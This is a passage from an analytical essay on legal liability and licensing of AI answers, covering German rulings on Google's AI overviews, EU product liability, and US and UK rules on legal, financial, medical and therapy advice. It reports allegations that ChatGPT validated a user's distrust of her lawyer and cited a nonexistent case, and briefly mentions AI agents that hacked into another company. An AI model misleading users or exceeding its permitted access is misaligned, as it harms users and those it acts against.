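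The Munich approach is therefore stricter on paraphrases than the American *Roommates.com* test, but it doesn't make Google liable for accurate summaries of facts. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court considered a surgeon's complaint about an AI overview. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the court accepted that false AI answers can obstruct competition under certain conditions. PPC Land reports that the court dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

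### Checking an answer after a complaint

LG München I did not decide whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. The judges thought the duty might reasonably begin when Google receives notice, which the publishers had given. But they refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, because Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting the websites' owners.

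This duty requires more of Google than the Digital Services Act requires of an ordinary host. Under the Act, a notice gives a host knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent provider could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A host that receives the doctor's complaint about the review may be unable to find out what happened in the consulting room, but Google can at least check whether the pages behind its overview make the claim and whether they are about the same doctor. In the Munich case, opening the first cited article would have exposed the problem. Grünecker thinks this duty may matter more to search companies than whose content an overview is.

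Comparing an answer with its sources would reveal the invented link between the publishers and the other companies, but it would not show that an accusation copied accurately from a review was false.

A court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode on September 24, 2026, in case 8 O 268/26. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, by the lawyer Pfitzer (2026), explains that a doctor searched for his name with the German word for being released from work duties and got an answer about a suspension, a criminal conviction and employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor. The doctor complained the same day, and Google told him it would take no action. A lawyer's letter also failed, so he obtained an injunction, less than four weeks after learning of the answer.

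The Aachen judges thought Google could easily have checked the complaint by entering the doctor's objections into its own AI, which would have identified the mistake. This isn't a safe general method, because a model might also confirm an unfounded objection. Comparing the answer with the articles about the other professor would be more reliable.

Correcting an AI answer also differs from deleting a web page because the system writes a new answer for each search, so there may be no stored text to remove. In Munich, Google pointed out that the disputed overviews no longer appeared. A later version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious business. The court still granted the injunction because the false claims could return and Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty. To comply, Google may have to keep those claims from reappearing in different words.

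### Appeals and other German rulings

According to Tech Times, Google said in June that it would appeal the Munich ruling, but the Aachen court still relied on it in September. The Munich and Berlin rulings both came from interim injunction proceedings. Under German procedure, such cases can go to a higher regional court but not to the Federal Court of Justice.

A case from Hamm could reach the Federal Court of Justice instead. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, reports that the higher regional court there recognized a similar duty under unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal. Vetrugno also cites a 2025 Hamburg ruling on a false statement that a chatbot invented, and sees the German courts converging. That seems right for invented claims about people and companies, but the Berlin ruling doesn't fit that pattern, and the Frankfurt plaintiff lost. None of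 these rulings comes from the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on whether the Digital Services Act exempts AI overviews.

### Product liability from December 9, 2026

An injunction against a false answer doesn't compensate a patient who has already taken the wrong antibiotic. The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help, because it makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. The directive applies only to products put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, and it excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

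This directive treats neutral and active software alike. A search tool that misses page 41 and a program that recommends amoxicillin-clavulanate are both products, and either is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A keyword search that correctly finds the word "allergy" is probably not defective just because the nurse used other words. The maker of a tool advertised as finding every allergy in a record would have a harder time defending the same omission.

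The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data, and only individuals can claim compensation. It would not help the Munich publishers or a doctor whose only loss is patients who believed a false review.

A patient harmed by a wrong answer faces a further difficulty because, under the directive's recitals, information is not a product. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a case under the old rules, a newspaper column had recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service and not part of the printed paper.

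A software maker could argue that a wrong antibiotic recommendation is also just bad information. The patient could reply that the software's function is to generate recommendations, so a dangerous one means the product failed. The patient has the better argument if the model composed the recommendation, but the horseradish ruling would help the maker if the software only displayed someone else's mistaken article. The difference between carrying and producing information could therefore still matter, even though both kinds of software are products.

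The patient would normally have to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In the pneumonia case, the maker might have to produce a log of the pages its software retrieved, which would show whether page 41 reached the model.

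## Legal information and legal advice

Liability rules mostly apply after a statement has done harm, while licensing law can forbid a statement in advance, even if it is accurate and free of charge. Americans may represent themselves in court, but with few exceptions only a licensed lawyer may advise someone else about their case. Anyone else who does so commits the unauthorized practice of law, which can bring civil and criminal penalties in New York.

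The oldest reason for licensing lawyers is to protect the client. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. The court said that licensing protected the litigant from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Licensing also spares judges and opponents some badly prepared cases and shields lawyers from competition. By the late 1800s corporations were doing legal work without lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois banned them from providing legal services to customers.

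These reasons don't settle what counts as advice. New York's highest court includes in the practice of law "the rendering of legal advice and opinions directed to particular clients". Under that wording, a provider can say a great deal about the law as long as it doesn't address one person's case.

### A book of forms and a typing service

Norman Dacey, a Connecticut estate planner with no law license, published *How to Avoid Probate!* in 1965. The book explained how to pass on property without probate, the court process for settling a dead person's affairs. Most of its pages were blank forms with instructions for filling them in. The New York County Lawyers' Association took him to court, and an intermediate appeals court found that he had practiced law.

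New York's highest court reversed that decision in 1967 and adopted the dissenting judge's opinion. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) attributes the reversal to the First Amendment, but the judge also relied on a definition of legal practice, whose essential element he described as advising a particular person in a particular situation. Dacey never learned his readers' circumstances, and a reader with two children and a house had to choose the form and apply the instructions alone.

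A year earlier, Connecticut's highest court had ruled against Dacey in a case about his own business. It held that he was practicing law when he prepared wills and trusts for individual customers.

A typist can copy a customer's facts onto a form without assessing them. Marilyn Brumbaugh ran a secretarial service in Florida that prepared divorce papers. In *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), the state's supreme court allowed her to sell blank forms and general printed explanations, and to type onto the forms whatever customers gave her in writing. She could not tell customers which forms they needed, how best to fill them out or where to file them.

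In effect, the court allowed her only to pass along the information customers gave her. On a strict reading, if a customer with two children listed only one, she had to type one and couldn't ask about the other. Florida later relaxed this rule, and nonlawyers there may now ask for the facts needed to fill in court-approved forms, though they still may not give legal advice.

### Software that chooses the clauses

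Quicken Family Lawyer, a program from Parsons Technology, went further than Brumbaugh. It asked users about their circumstances, suggested documents and adapted the text to their answers. In January 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that this was the unauthorized practice of law. Parsons argued that it had only published a kind of book, but a book's text doesn't change to suit each reader. The judge held the company responsible for what its program did with users' answers, even though nobody at the company saw them.

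The Texas legislature responded within months by excluding books, forms, software and similar products from the practice of law if they state clearly and conspicuously that they are no substitute for an attorney's advice. A federal appeals court then vacated the ruling against Parsons. The legislature let companies sell tailored documents as long as they printed a warning, without finding that such software merely carries information. The law's wording could well cover a chatbot, although legislators in 1999 were thinking of boxed software and websites.

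In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), customers in Missouri answered an online questionnaire, and LegalZoom's software used the answers to assemble a will or other document. Employees checked the document for completeness, spelling and consistency before sending it out. The federal judge contrasted this with a do-it-yourself kit, whose buyer fills in the blanks, and concluded that LegalZoom's customers were paying the company to prepare a document. She gave weight to the work of the people who had programmed Missouri law into the software and those who checked the results. LegalZoom failed to get most of the case dismissed before trial, and then settled.

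South Carolina's highest court approved LegalZoom's service in 2014. According to Bloomberg Law, the court reasoned that the company was helping customers fill out forms with their own inputs, not giving legal advice.

I'd put the difference this way.

Software that only inserts a customer's name leaves every choice to the customer. But if it drops a clause because the customer has no children, it applies a programmer's earlier decision that childless people don't need the clause. FDA's 2011 rule for medical data treated conversion by rules fixed in advance as a sign of passing information along. But in *Janson*, the fixed rules counted against the company because they contained its decisions about the law.

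### Advisers who follow a guide

Upsolve, a nonprofit, wants to train people without law licenses to help New Yorkers whom creditors have sued. One volunteer is John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), debt collection makes up about a quarter of the suits in New York's state courts, and defendants lose 70% to 90% of these suits by default because they never appear. The state offers a one-page form for answering such a suit, but some of its boxes use terms such as "laches", a defense based on the creditor's unreasonable delay.

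Upsolve's "Justice Advocates" would ask each client simple questions, then use the answers to advise whether to respond and which boxes to check. They would have to stay within a training guide reviewed by outside experts, so much of the legal judgment would come from the guide, and the advocate would match it to the client. Both sides still agreed that this was the practice of law. Precedent supported that view. In 2002, a New York court held that a paralegal had practiced law by using "independent judgment" to help a client fill out a form.

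Upsolve argued instead that the First Amendment protects the advice. New York replied that it was regulating conduct, namely "applying legal knowledge, judgment, and skill to the facts of a client's case", which comes before anyone speaks. The Second Circuit disagreed, because an advocate who worked out the right answer and kept quiet would break no law. The state was therefore regulating the communication. But the court held that the restriction didn't depend on the message, since it applied equally to people advising creditors and debtors. New York only had to show that the restriction served an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

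On March 6, 2026, Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed the case under that standard. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reproduces much of his opinion. He wrote that Upsolve could publish its guide online or as a pamphlet, including all its advice on when to raise each defense. But it could not apply the guide to one person's case, because people are most likely to rely on bad advice and be harmed by it when the advice is about their own case.

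The Supreme Court declined on March 30 to review the September 2025 decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). That decision is still the latest reported appellate ruling, but Upsolve has appealed Kaplan's ruling to the Second Circuit, where the Cato Institute (2026) filed a brief in June. Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, identifies the main question in the new appeal as whether New York needs evidence that the advice harms anyone.

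### One tenant's question in four forms

Suppose a tenant's heating fails. The tenant emails the landlord on January 3, still has no heat on January 20, and asks whether to pay February's rent. An invented state statute reads, "A tenant may withhold rent if the landlord fails to restore heat within 14 days of receiving written notice."

| Answer | What it does with the tenant's facts | Likely status in New York if a nonlawyer gives it |
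|---|---|---|
| The statute's text | Nothing, apart from helping to find the statute | Information |
| "If the heat is still off 14 days after your landlord gets written notice, the law lets you withhold rent." | Nothing | Information |
| "Your 14 days ended on January 17, so you may withhold rent." | Applies the rule to the tenant's dates | Advice |
| "Don't pay February's rent." | Recommends an action | Advice |

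The second and third answers fall on different sides of the line between legal information and legal advice, but the tenant could get from the second to the third by adding 14 to 3. Brumbaugh's customers and Dacey's readers had to do such steps themselves. Withholding the third answer does little to protect a tenant who can do the addition.

But the third answer also contains assumptions that are easy to miss. It depends on an email counting as written notice and on the landlord having received it the same day. If the landlord restored the heat on January 10 and it failed again two days later, the tenant might have to give notice again. A lawyer would ask about these things, and a good chatbot might too. The second answer leaves them open, which is more accurate but less helpful to someone who doesn't know they matter.

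Telling the tenant not to pay requires more judgment than counting days. The landlord may sue for eviction even if the tenant is right, and a tenant who has spent the money will be in trouble if the judge disagrees. Someone advising this tenant should ask about earlier missed payments and consider whether setting the rent aside would be safer. None of that is in the statute. New York's test treats the third and fourth answers alike because both concern a particular person, although the fourth involves a judgment about which risks the tenant should take.

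Even the first answer can involve judgment when it comes from a chatbot. If the tenant describes the whole situation and the model quotes one statute word for word, it has chosen that statute based on the tenant's facts. A law librarian might do the same, and few people would call that practicing law. But if a second statute requires tenants to deposit withheld rent with the court, a model that quotes only the first misleads the tenant, even though it has added no words of its own.

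### The complaint in Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In a complaint filed against OpenAI in federal court in Illinois on March 4, Nippon Life (2026) alleges that ChatGPT did much more than quote statutes. The insurer had stopped paying disability benefits to Graciela Dela Torre, who was covered by her employer's policy. She sued the insurer and settled in January 2024, accepting a payment and giving up all claims under the policy. The court dismissed her case permanently.

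A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case, and he replied that she couldn't. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT concluded he was. She fired her lawyers. ChatGPT then allegedly proposed grounds for reopening the case, including that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and drafted the motion.

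The judge denied the motion to reopen in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had begun a second suit against other companies, and she soon added Nippon Life. According to the complaint, she followed the motion to reopen with 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices or statements in the first case, and filed 44 motions and similar papers in the second, plus 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT drafted or helped with all of them.

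One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina. Nippon Life found no such decision. The Illinois Supreme Court has decided a case of that name about arbitration, so the model may have garbled a real case.

Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois. It makes three claims:

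- OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- OpenAI helped her abuse the legal process.
- OpenAI practiced law without a license.

Nippon Life bases its licensing claim on the Illinois Attorney Act, a law from the 1800s that says "no person" may practice law without a license. Kalish points out that the company did not plead the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, the 1917 ban on corporate legal services, which seems a more obvious fit for a corporate defendant. Relying on the Attorney Act lets OpenAI dispute whether ChatGPT is a person. That act also treats a violation as contempt of court, which doesn't obviously entitle the other side in a lawsuit to damages.

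Nippon Life has a stronger position on the acts themselves. Illinois courts define the practice of law to include preparing pleadings and "all advice to clients". Kalish thinks the case would be clear-cut if a friend had given Dela Torre the same help.

### Can a tool draft a motion without knowing anything?

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that the chatbot isn't a person and doesn't possess or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". In the same filing, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a helpful tool and research aid that advances access to justice in courts". It argues that Dela Torre was entitled to use such a tool to represent herself, and that the judge in her case was the right person to decide whether her arguments were appropriate.

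According to Kalish, Nippon Life replies that a company is responsible for its tool under product liability law. Plaintiffs have also taken this approach in design-defect suits over chatbots. Nippon Life says that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model and knew of Dela Torre's chats through its monitoring. It also cites Stanford scholars who found that AI agents persist, adapt and strategize in ways that the law associates with intent. OpenAI answers that persistence isn't enough and that the question is whether the system desired the outcome.

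Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by calling ChatGPT useful while denying that it has intentions or legal skill. The accusation is only partly fair. Dacey's book was useful without having intentions, so ChatGPT could be too. But the claim that ChatGPT uses no legal skill of any degree is harder to reconcile with its usefulness. A program that can find a procedural rule, apply it to a person's story and draft a motion has legal skill in the ordinary, practical sense, even if it often uses that skill badly. OpenAI can avoid the contradiction by defining "skill" as a human faculty, but then its claim does little to help the court decide whether the motion contained legal advice.

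The two claims about the settlement and the lawsuits do depend on knowledge or intent. To win on the settlement, Nippon Life has to show that OpenAI knew of the contract and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. The complaint says she described the settlement to ChatGPT, but it identifies no employee who read those chats. It also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged, but that is very different from intending Dela Torre to break her contract. OpenAI's argument is strong on these points.

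Nippon Life has tried to strengthen its case with OpenAI's account of how its AI agents hacked into another company. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as acting on facts they knew. This description makes it awkward for OpenAI to say that its models merely predict words. But it is weak evidence about Dela Torre's chats in early 2025, because engineers can describe a system's behavior this way without settling whether the system has intentions in the legal sense.

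The licensing claim is different because the definition Nippon Life cites covers preparing pleadings and giving advice, and doesn't mention intent. The judge in the *Parsons* case didn't have to decide whether a program can intend anything before holding that its maker had practiced law. OpenAI's better defense is that Dela Torre did the legal work. Kaitlyn Stone, a lawyer quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *Can ChatGPT practice law?*, notes that ChatGPT produces nothing without a user's input. That is true, but lawyers also act at their clients' request. The defense is strongest when the user supplied the legal theory, but Nippon Life alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT supplied it here.

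OpenAI later changed its terms of use, which since October 29, 2025 have barred people from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement. Nippon Life presents this as a new prohibition that came too late. Bloomberg Law describes it as mostly a change of wording and reports that ChatGPT still gave legal advice when asked. The terms make the user responsible for complying, though the user may be the person least able to tell tailored advice from general information.

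The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, with no reported ruling on OpenAI's motion.

### Access to help and protection from bad help

A strict rule would affect Dela Torre and Upsolve's clients differently. Dela Torre already had correct advice from a lawyer, and the chatbot replaced it with bad advice. Many people facing debt suits have nobody to advise them, and they lose without a judge examining the claim. Help that is correct most of the time could be much better for them than no help.

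Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* reports that legal-aid organizations and consumer-law experts supported New York, while the NAACP and the National Center for Access to Justice supported Upsolve. The legal-aid organizations evidently worry that untrained or dishonest advisers might harm their poor clients. Kaplan shared that concern and said that a court should consider everyone who might offer such advice, not just a careful nonprofit.

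Licensing also gives clients someone to hold responsible. *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (Richardson and Panebianco, Bloomberg Law, 2026) points out that a lawyer who gives reckless advice can face a malpractice suit or lose their license, while chatbots have so far faced neither. A chatbot's disclaimer makes it even harder to recover damages, because a malpractice claim normally requires some agreement to give legal advice. The other side in a dispute can also lose money. Nippon Life, whose opponent asked ChatGPT for help, puts its costs at about $300,000.

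Chatbots have already made the old rule difficult to enforce. Kalish cites two studies that found text flagged as AI-written in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers. Detection software makes mistakes, so the figure is approximate, but it suggests that many litigants are getting this help regardless of the licensing statutes. It doesn't show how often the help is good. A court could learn more about that by comparing the outcomes of similar debt or eviction cases with and without AI help than by asking whether an answer mentioned the tenant's dates.

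### New York's chatbot bill and state reforms

New York Senate Bill 7263, which state senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in April 2025, would make companies liable when such advice causes harm. The original text, as quoted by the law firm Dechert, would stop a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws already forbid an unlicensed person to give. People harmed by a violation could sue, and telling users they were talking to a machine would be no defense, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Texas took almost the opposite approach to software in 1999.

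The original bill uses the word "information," but it covers only what would be unauthorized practice if a human did it. A chatbot could therefore still explain the heating statute, as a person may. If it counted the tenant's 14 days, its owner might be liable for any resulting harm. Bloomberg Law's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that judges would have to guess where information ends and practice begins. Judges already have to do that for human advisers, but a chatbot may go from information to practice thousands of times a day, and its owner can't review each conversation first.

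*New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) explains that the bill would apply to whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not to an outside developer that only licenses the technology. A tenants' association that built a chatbot on a licensed model could therefore be liable when the model's developer was not.

Senators amended the bill on May 26, 2026, adding a definition of the professions it covers, and sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). It was still in the committee in November. The Assembly's version reached its third reading, the last stage before a vote, on June 1.

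Some other states have allowed more people to give legal help. In 2022, Alaska's supreme court adopted a rule that lets trained nonlawyers assist clients under the supervision of the state's legal-aid organization. In 2024, South Carolina's supreme court approved a pilot program in which volunteers trained by the NAACP give limited advice to tenants facing eviction. These volunteers can discuss a tenant's own case, whereas New York forbids Upsolve's advocates from discussing a debtor's case.

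Utah went further in 2020 by letting its regulators authorize businesses that provide legal services through nonlawyers or software. The businesses must report data on their services and complaints of harm, so regulators can judge them partly by what happens to their customers.

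## General information and personal advice in finance, medicine and therapy

New York lets anyone publish a guide to debt lawsuits but allows only lawyers to advise a person about their own lawsuit. American investment law similarly separates newsletters from advisers. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 generally requires people who are paid for advice about securities to register. It excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

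### A convicted adviser's newsletter

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory company until 1981, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked its registration. He had been convicted of crimes that included stealing from a bank and misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing newsletters that recommended particular stocks, and the largest newsletter had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. The SEC sued to stop him from publishing them.

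In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled for Lowe. The majority held that the Act covers people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns", and that recommending a specific stock doesn't make a publication personal. It also considered the newsletters disinterested, since nothing suggested that Lowe was promoting shares he had a stake in. Although Lowe had advertised two issues a month and produced only eight in 15 months, the court accepted the newsletters as regular because he hadn't timed them to market events the way a tipster would.

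Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline. The trial judge barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, in individual letters or in person, and Lowe didn't contest the ban on a hotline for personalized advice. This meant he couldn't discuss a caller's portfolio, although he could still tell thousands of readers to sell a stock.

Justice White, joined by two colleagues, thought that Lowe was an adviser under the Act but that the First Amendment protected his newsletters. White thought professional practice begins when someone "purports to exercise judgment on behalf of the client" in light of that client's needs.

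### Software that knows a customer's savings

A typical automated adviser, often called a robo-adviser, asks about a customer's age, income, goals and tolerance for losses, then chooses a portfolio. The company counts as an adviser rather than a publisher, even if no employee sees the answers. SEC staff wrote in 2017 that robo-advisers owe their clients the same duties as other registered advisers, and suggested that they check whether their questionnaires collect enough information and catch inconsistent answers. An SEC rule amended in 2024 lets firms that advise only through a website register federally even if they are small. It defines their service as advice that software generates from personal information each client supplies.

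Suppose a 60-year-old American has $90,000 in savings, $60,000 of it in her employer's shares. She pays for a chatbot and links it to her brokerage account. After a bad week in the market, she asks whether she should do anything. The chatbot replies that two-thirds of her savings depend on one company and that she should sell half the shares.

That answer has little in common with Lowe's newsletters. It concerns one portfolio, only one person reads it, and she asked for it because prices had just moved. It might still be disinterested, unless the chatbot's owner earns money when she trades. The answer would be more like the newsletters if the chatbot had said only that people near retirement take a large risk by keeping most of their savings in one company.

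The Act covers only those in the business of giving investment advice, so the owner could argue that it sells a general-purpose tool. That defense is reasonable if people just happen to ask the chatbot about shares, but weak if the company built the link to brokerage accounts. Giving advice through chat instead of publishing it also invites scrutiny. In 2000 a federal judge in Chicago allowed the SEC's case against Yun Soo Oh Park, who recommended stocks through a website, a chat room and emails, to proceed even though Park argued that his advice was impersonal.

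### Britain's category between guidance and advice

In Britain, anyone may give general guidance, such as suggesting that a saver consider a tax-free investment account. Recommending a particular investment to a particular person is advice, which requires authorization. *PS25/22* (2025), a policy statement from the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's main financial regulator, estimates that the markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million consumers.

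Since April 6, 2026, firms have been able to offer a service between general information and personal advice, called targeted support. A firm divides customers into groups with common characteristics and prepares a suggestion for each group. A bank might define a group of people who have more than a year's spending in cash, no expensive debts and no investments, and suggest that they move some of the cash into a named fund. The firm recommends a specific product without studying the customer's finances in full.

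The UK government acknowledged in its *Targeted Support Consultation Response* (2025) that this would count as a "personal recommendation" under existing law. It kept that definition, to avoid disrupting existing advice services, and created a separate regulated activity. The new activity comes with several conditions:

- The firm needs specific permission from a financial regulator.
- The suggestion must suit people in the group, although the firm doesn't assess each person individually, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains.
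- The firm must explain the nature and limits of the service alongside the suggestion.
- The firm must stop if it knows, or ought to know, that the suggestion may not suit the individual, according to the law firm CMS's *Targeted support*.

Under the last condition, if a customer in the cash-rich group mentions that she is buying a house in the spring, the bank can't ignore this just because she fits the group. In its 2025 consultation, the FCA also proposed to stop firms from using targeted support to recommend a particular annuity or suggest merging pensions, according to the accountancy firm PwC.

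### Does targeted support reach AI systems?

An authorized bank could use a language model to sort customers and explain its suggestions, because the regime regulates the activity, not the technology. The FCA asked during the consultation whether the rules would let firms use AI responsibly. A model could easily define a group so narrowly that it has only one member. The rules restrict overly detailed groups, but the law firm TLT notes that a group must still be detailed enough for an authorized firm to tell whether a suggestion is suitable.

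A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot can't use the regime without permission, but it may not need the regime, because the FCA's published position is that users of such chatbots are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny.

Since 2018, an authorized firm has given regulated advice on most investments only when it makes a personal recommendation. The test for an unauthorized company is wider and can cover advice to an investor on the merits of buying a particular investment, even if the advice isn't tailored to that investor. If an authorized bank and an unauthorized chatbot company both made the same untailored statement to a customer that a certain fund was a good buy, the chatbot company could be giving regulated advice even though the bank was not.

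In July 2026 the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), Mills considered the boundary of regulation broadly sound, but under pressure from general-purpose AI that falls outside it and still influences consumers' decisions. He recommended that the FCA examine the effects of such systems within three to six months.

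In October the FCA urged AI providers to clarify the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Days later, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported that the regulator would not seek new legislation. For now, a bank needs permission to suggest a fund to a group of similar customers, but in the FCA's view a general-purpose chatbot doesn't need permission to discuss a person's entire finances.

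### Diagnosis and prescription renewals

American states define the practice of medicine mainly by what someone does for a patient. New York's statute covers diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease, pain, injury or physical condition. California defines diagnosis as any attempt, paid or unpaid, to establish by any method or device whether a person has a disorder. The definition includes taking someone's blood pressure but excludes machines that measure height or weight.

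Read literally, California's definition covers a chatbot that tells a user with a cough and a fever that they probably have pneumonia, but not a web page that lists its symptoms, because the page isn't about anyone in particular. But legislators wrote these statutes with human practitioners in mind, and a chatbot's owner could argue, as OpenAI does in the Nippon Life case, that software can't practice a profession.

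Utah has openly allowed software to do part of a doctor's job. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, excluding pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injections. After doctors review the first 250 renewals in a class of medicine, the system can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one. The pilot relaxes Utah's rules, but the state can't waive federal medical device law.

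An AI system that renews a prescription may have to make a judgment as well as pass along a doctor's earlier decision. For example, a patient who has taken an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure drug, for three years may now be pregnant. The drug can harm the fetus, so someone has to ask about pregnancy and stop the renewal. Utah's safeguards include limits on which drugs the system can renew and checks of its decisions against doctors' reviews. A ban on tailoring would not work here, because a prescription has to suit the patient.

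### What a therapy chatbot does and what it claims to be

Illinois took the opposite approach to therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and record-keeping, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions or produce treatment plans without a professional's review. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. The law exempts peer support, religious counseling and public self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

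California already prohibited people from falsely implying that they held a health care license. AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies those prohibitions to companies that develop or deploy AI, and covers both their advertising and their chatbots' responses. A chatbot may not imply that a licensed human is providing its advice.

The two laws would treat the same conversation differently:

| What the chatbot tells a user | Illinois therapy law | California's AB 489 |
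|---|---|---|
| "Slow breathing helps many people during a panic attack." | Probably allowed as self-help material | Allowed |
| "You have panic disorder. Do this exercise nightly and report back to me." | Probably forbidden | Not covered |
| "I'm a licensed therapist. Slow breathing helps many people." | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |

California's ordinary licensing laws might still cover the second statement. AB 489 is easier to enforce, since an investigator can ask a chatbot whether it is a therapist and record the answer. But a chatbot that never mentions a license can still give harmful treatment. Illinois tries to prevent that harm, so someone has to decide when comforting a person becomes therapy. Its exemption for self-help materials also depends partly on how they are presented, which gives companies a reason to call their products wellness apps.

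### Can a state license advice?

Restrictions on therapy and advice limit what people may say, so they can be challenged under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court strengthened some of those challenges on March 31, 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado, wanted to help clients, including minors, who hoped to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado prohibited licensed counselors from attempting such changes with minors but let them support a client's gender transition. The state argued that it was regulating a treatment and therefore conduct.

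Eight justices sided with Chiles. Justice Gorsuch wrote that her speech "does not become conduct just because the State may call it that". Because she used only words, and Colorado allowed counselors to express one view but not the other, the lower courts should have applied much stricter review. Gorsuch warned that when psychiatrists still classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, a state could have used Colorado's reasoning to forbid counselors to affirm their gay clients.

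Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, replied that a state may prohibit a harmful treatment even if it consists of words. Courts have long held doctors liable for bad advice, and she cited a 1911 case in which Colorado's definition of practicing medicine included recommending a treatment. Legislators can change the law if medical opinion changes. She feared that professionals could now claim a constitutional right to give substandard care. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* similarly argues that the ruling "dramatically shrinks" the power to limit what professionals say.

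That is a serious concern for rules about how licensed therapists talk to clients, but the ruling is a much less direct threat to rules about who may give advice. The majority observed that licensing laws have traditionally set qualifications, which is different from dictating a professional's views. Colorado had conceded that unlicensed life coaches could lawfully give the advice it forbade Chiles to give, so the case didn't test whether a state may stop unlicensed people from advising. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote that a law restricting a subject without favoring one side would raise a harder question.

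Under White's opinion in *Lowe*, the answer to that question would favor the states, because he thought licensing people who exercise judgment for individual clients didn't restrict free speech at all. Jackson quoted that opinion, but it never had majority support.

Illinois could defend its law by pointing out that it bars AI therapy whatever view the chatbot expresses. A challenger could reply that a peer-support group is allowed to say the same comforting words. California's law is safer, since states have long been able to punish fraud. Rules on AI prescribing are also fairly secure, because a prescription authorizes a pharmacist to supply a drug, and the majority emphasized that Chiles prescribed nothing. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, the Florida judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold that it did.

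### A chatbot that remembers

Many chatbots save notes about a user and add them to later prompts. Suppose the pneumonia patient told a chatbot about the penicillin reaction and, months later, asks only which antibiotics doctors use for pneumonia. A textbook answer would include amoxicillin. If the chatbot leaves it out because of the saved note, the answer still looks like general information, and the patient can't tell that the chatbot tailored it.

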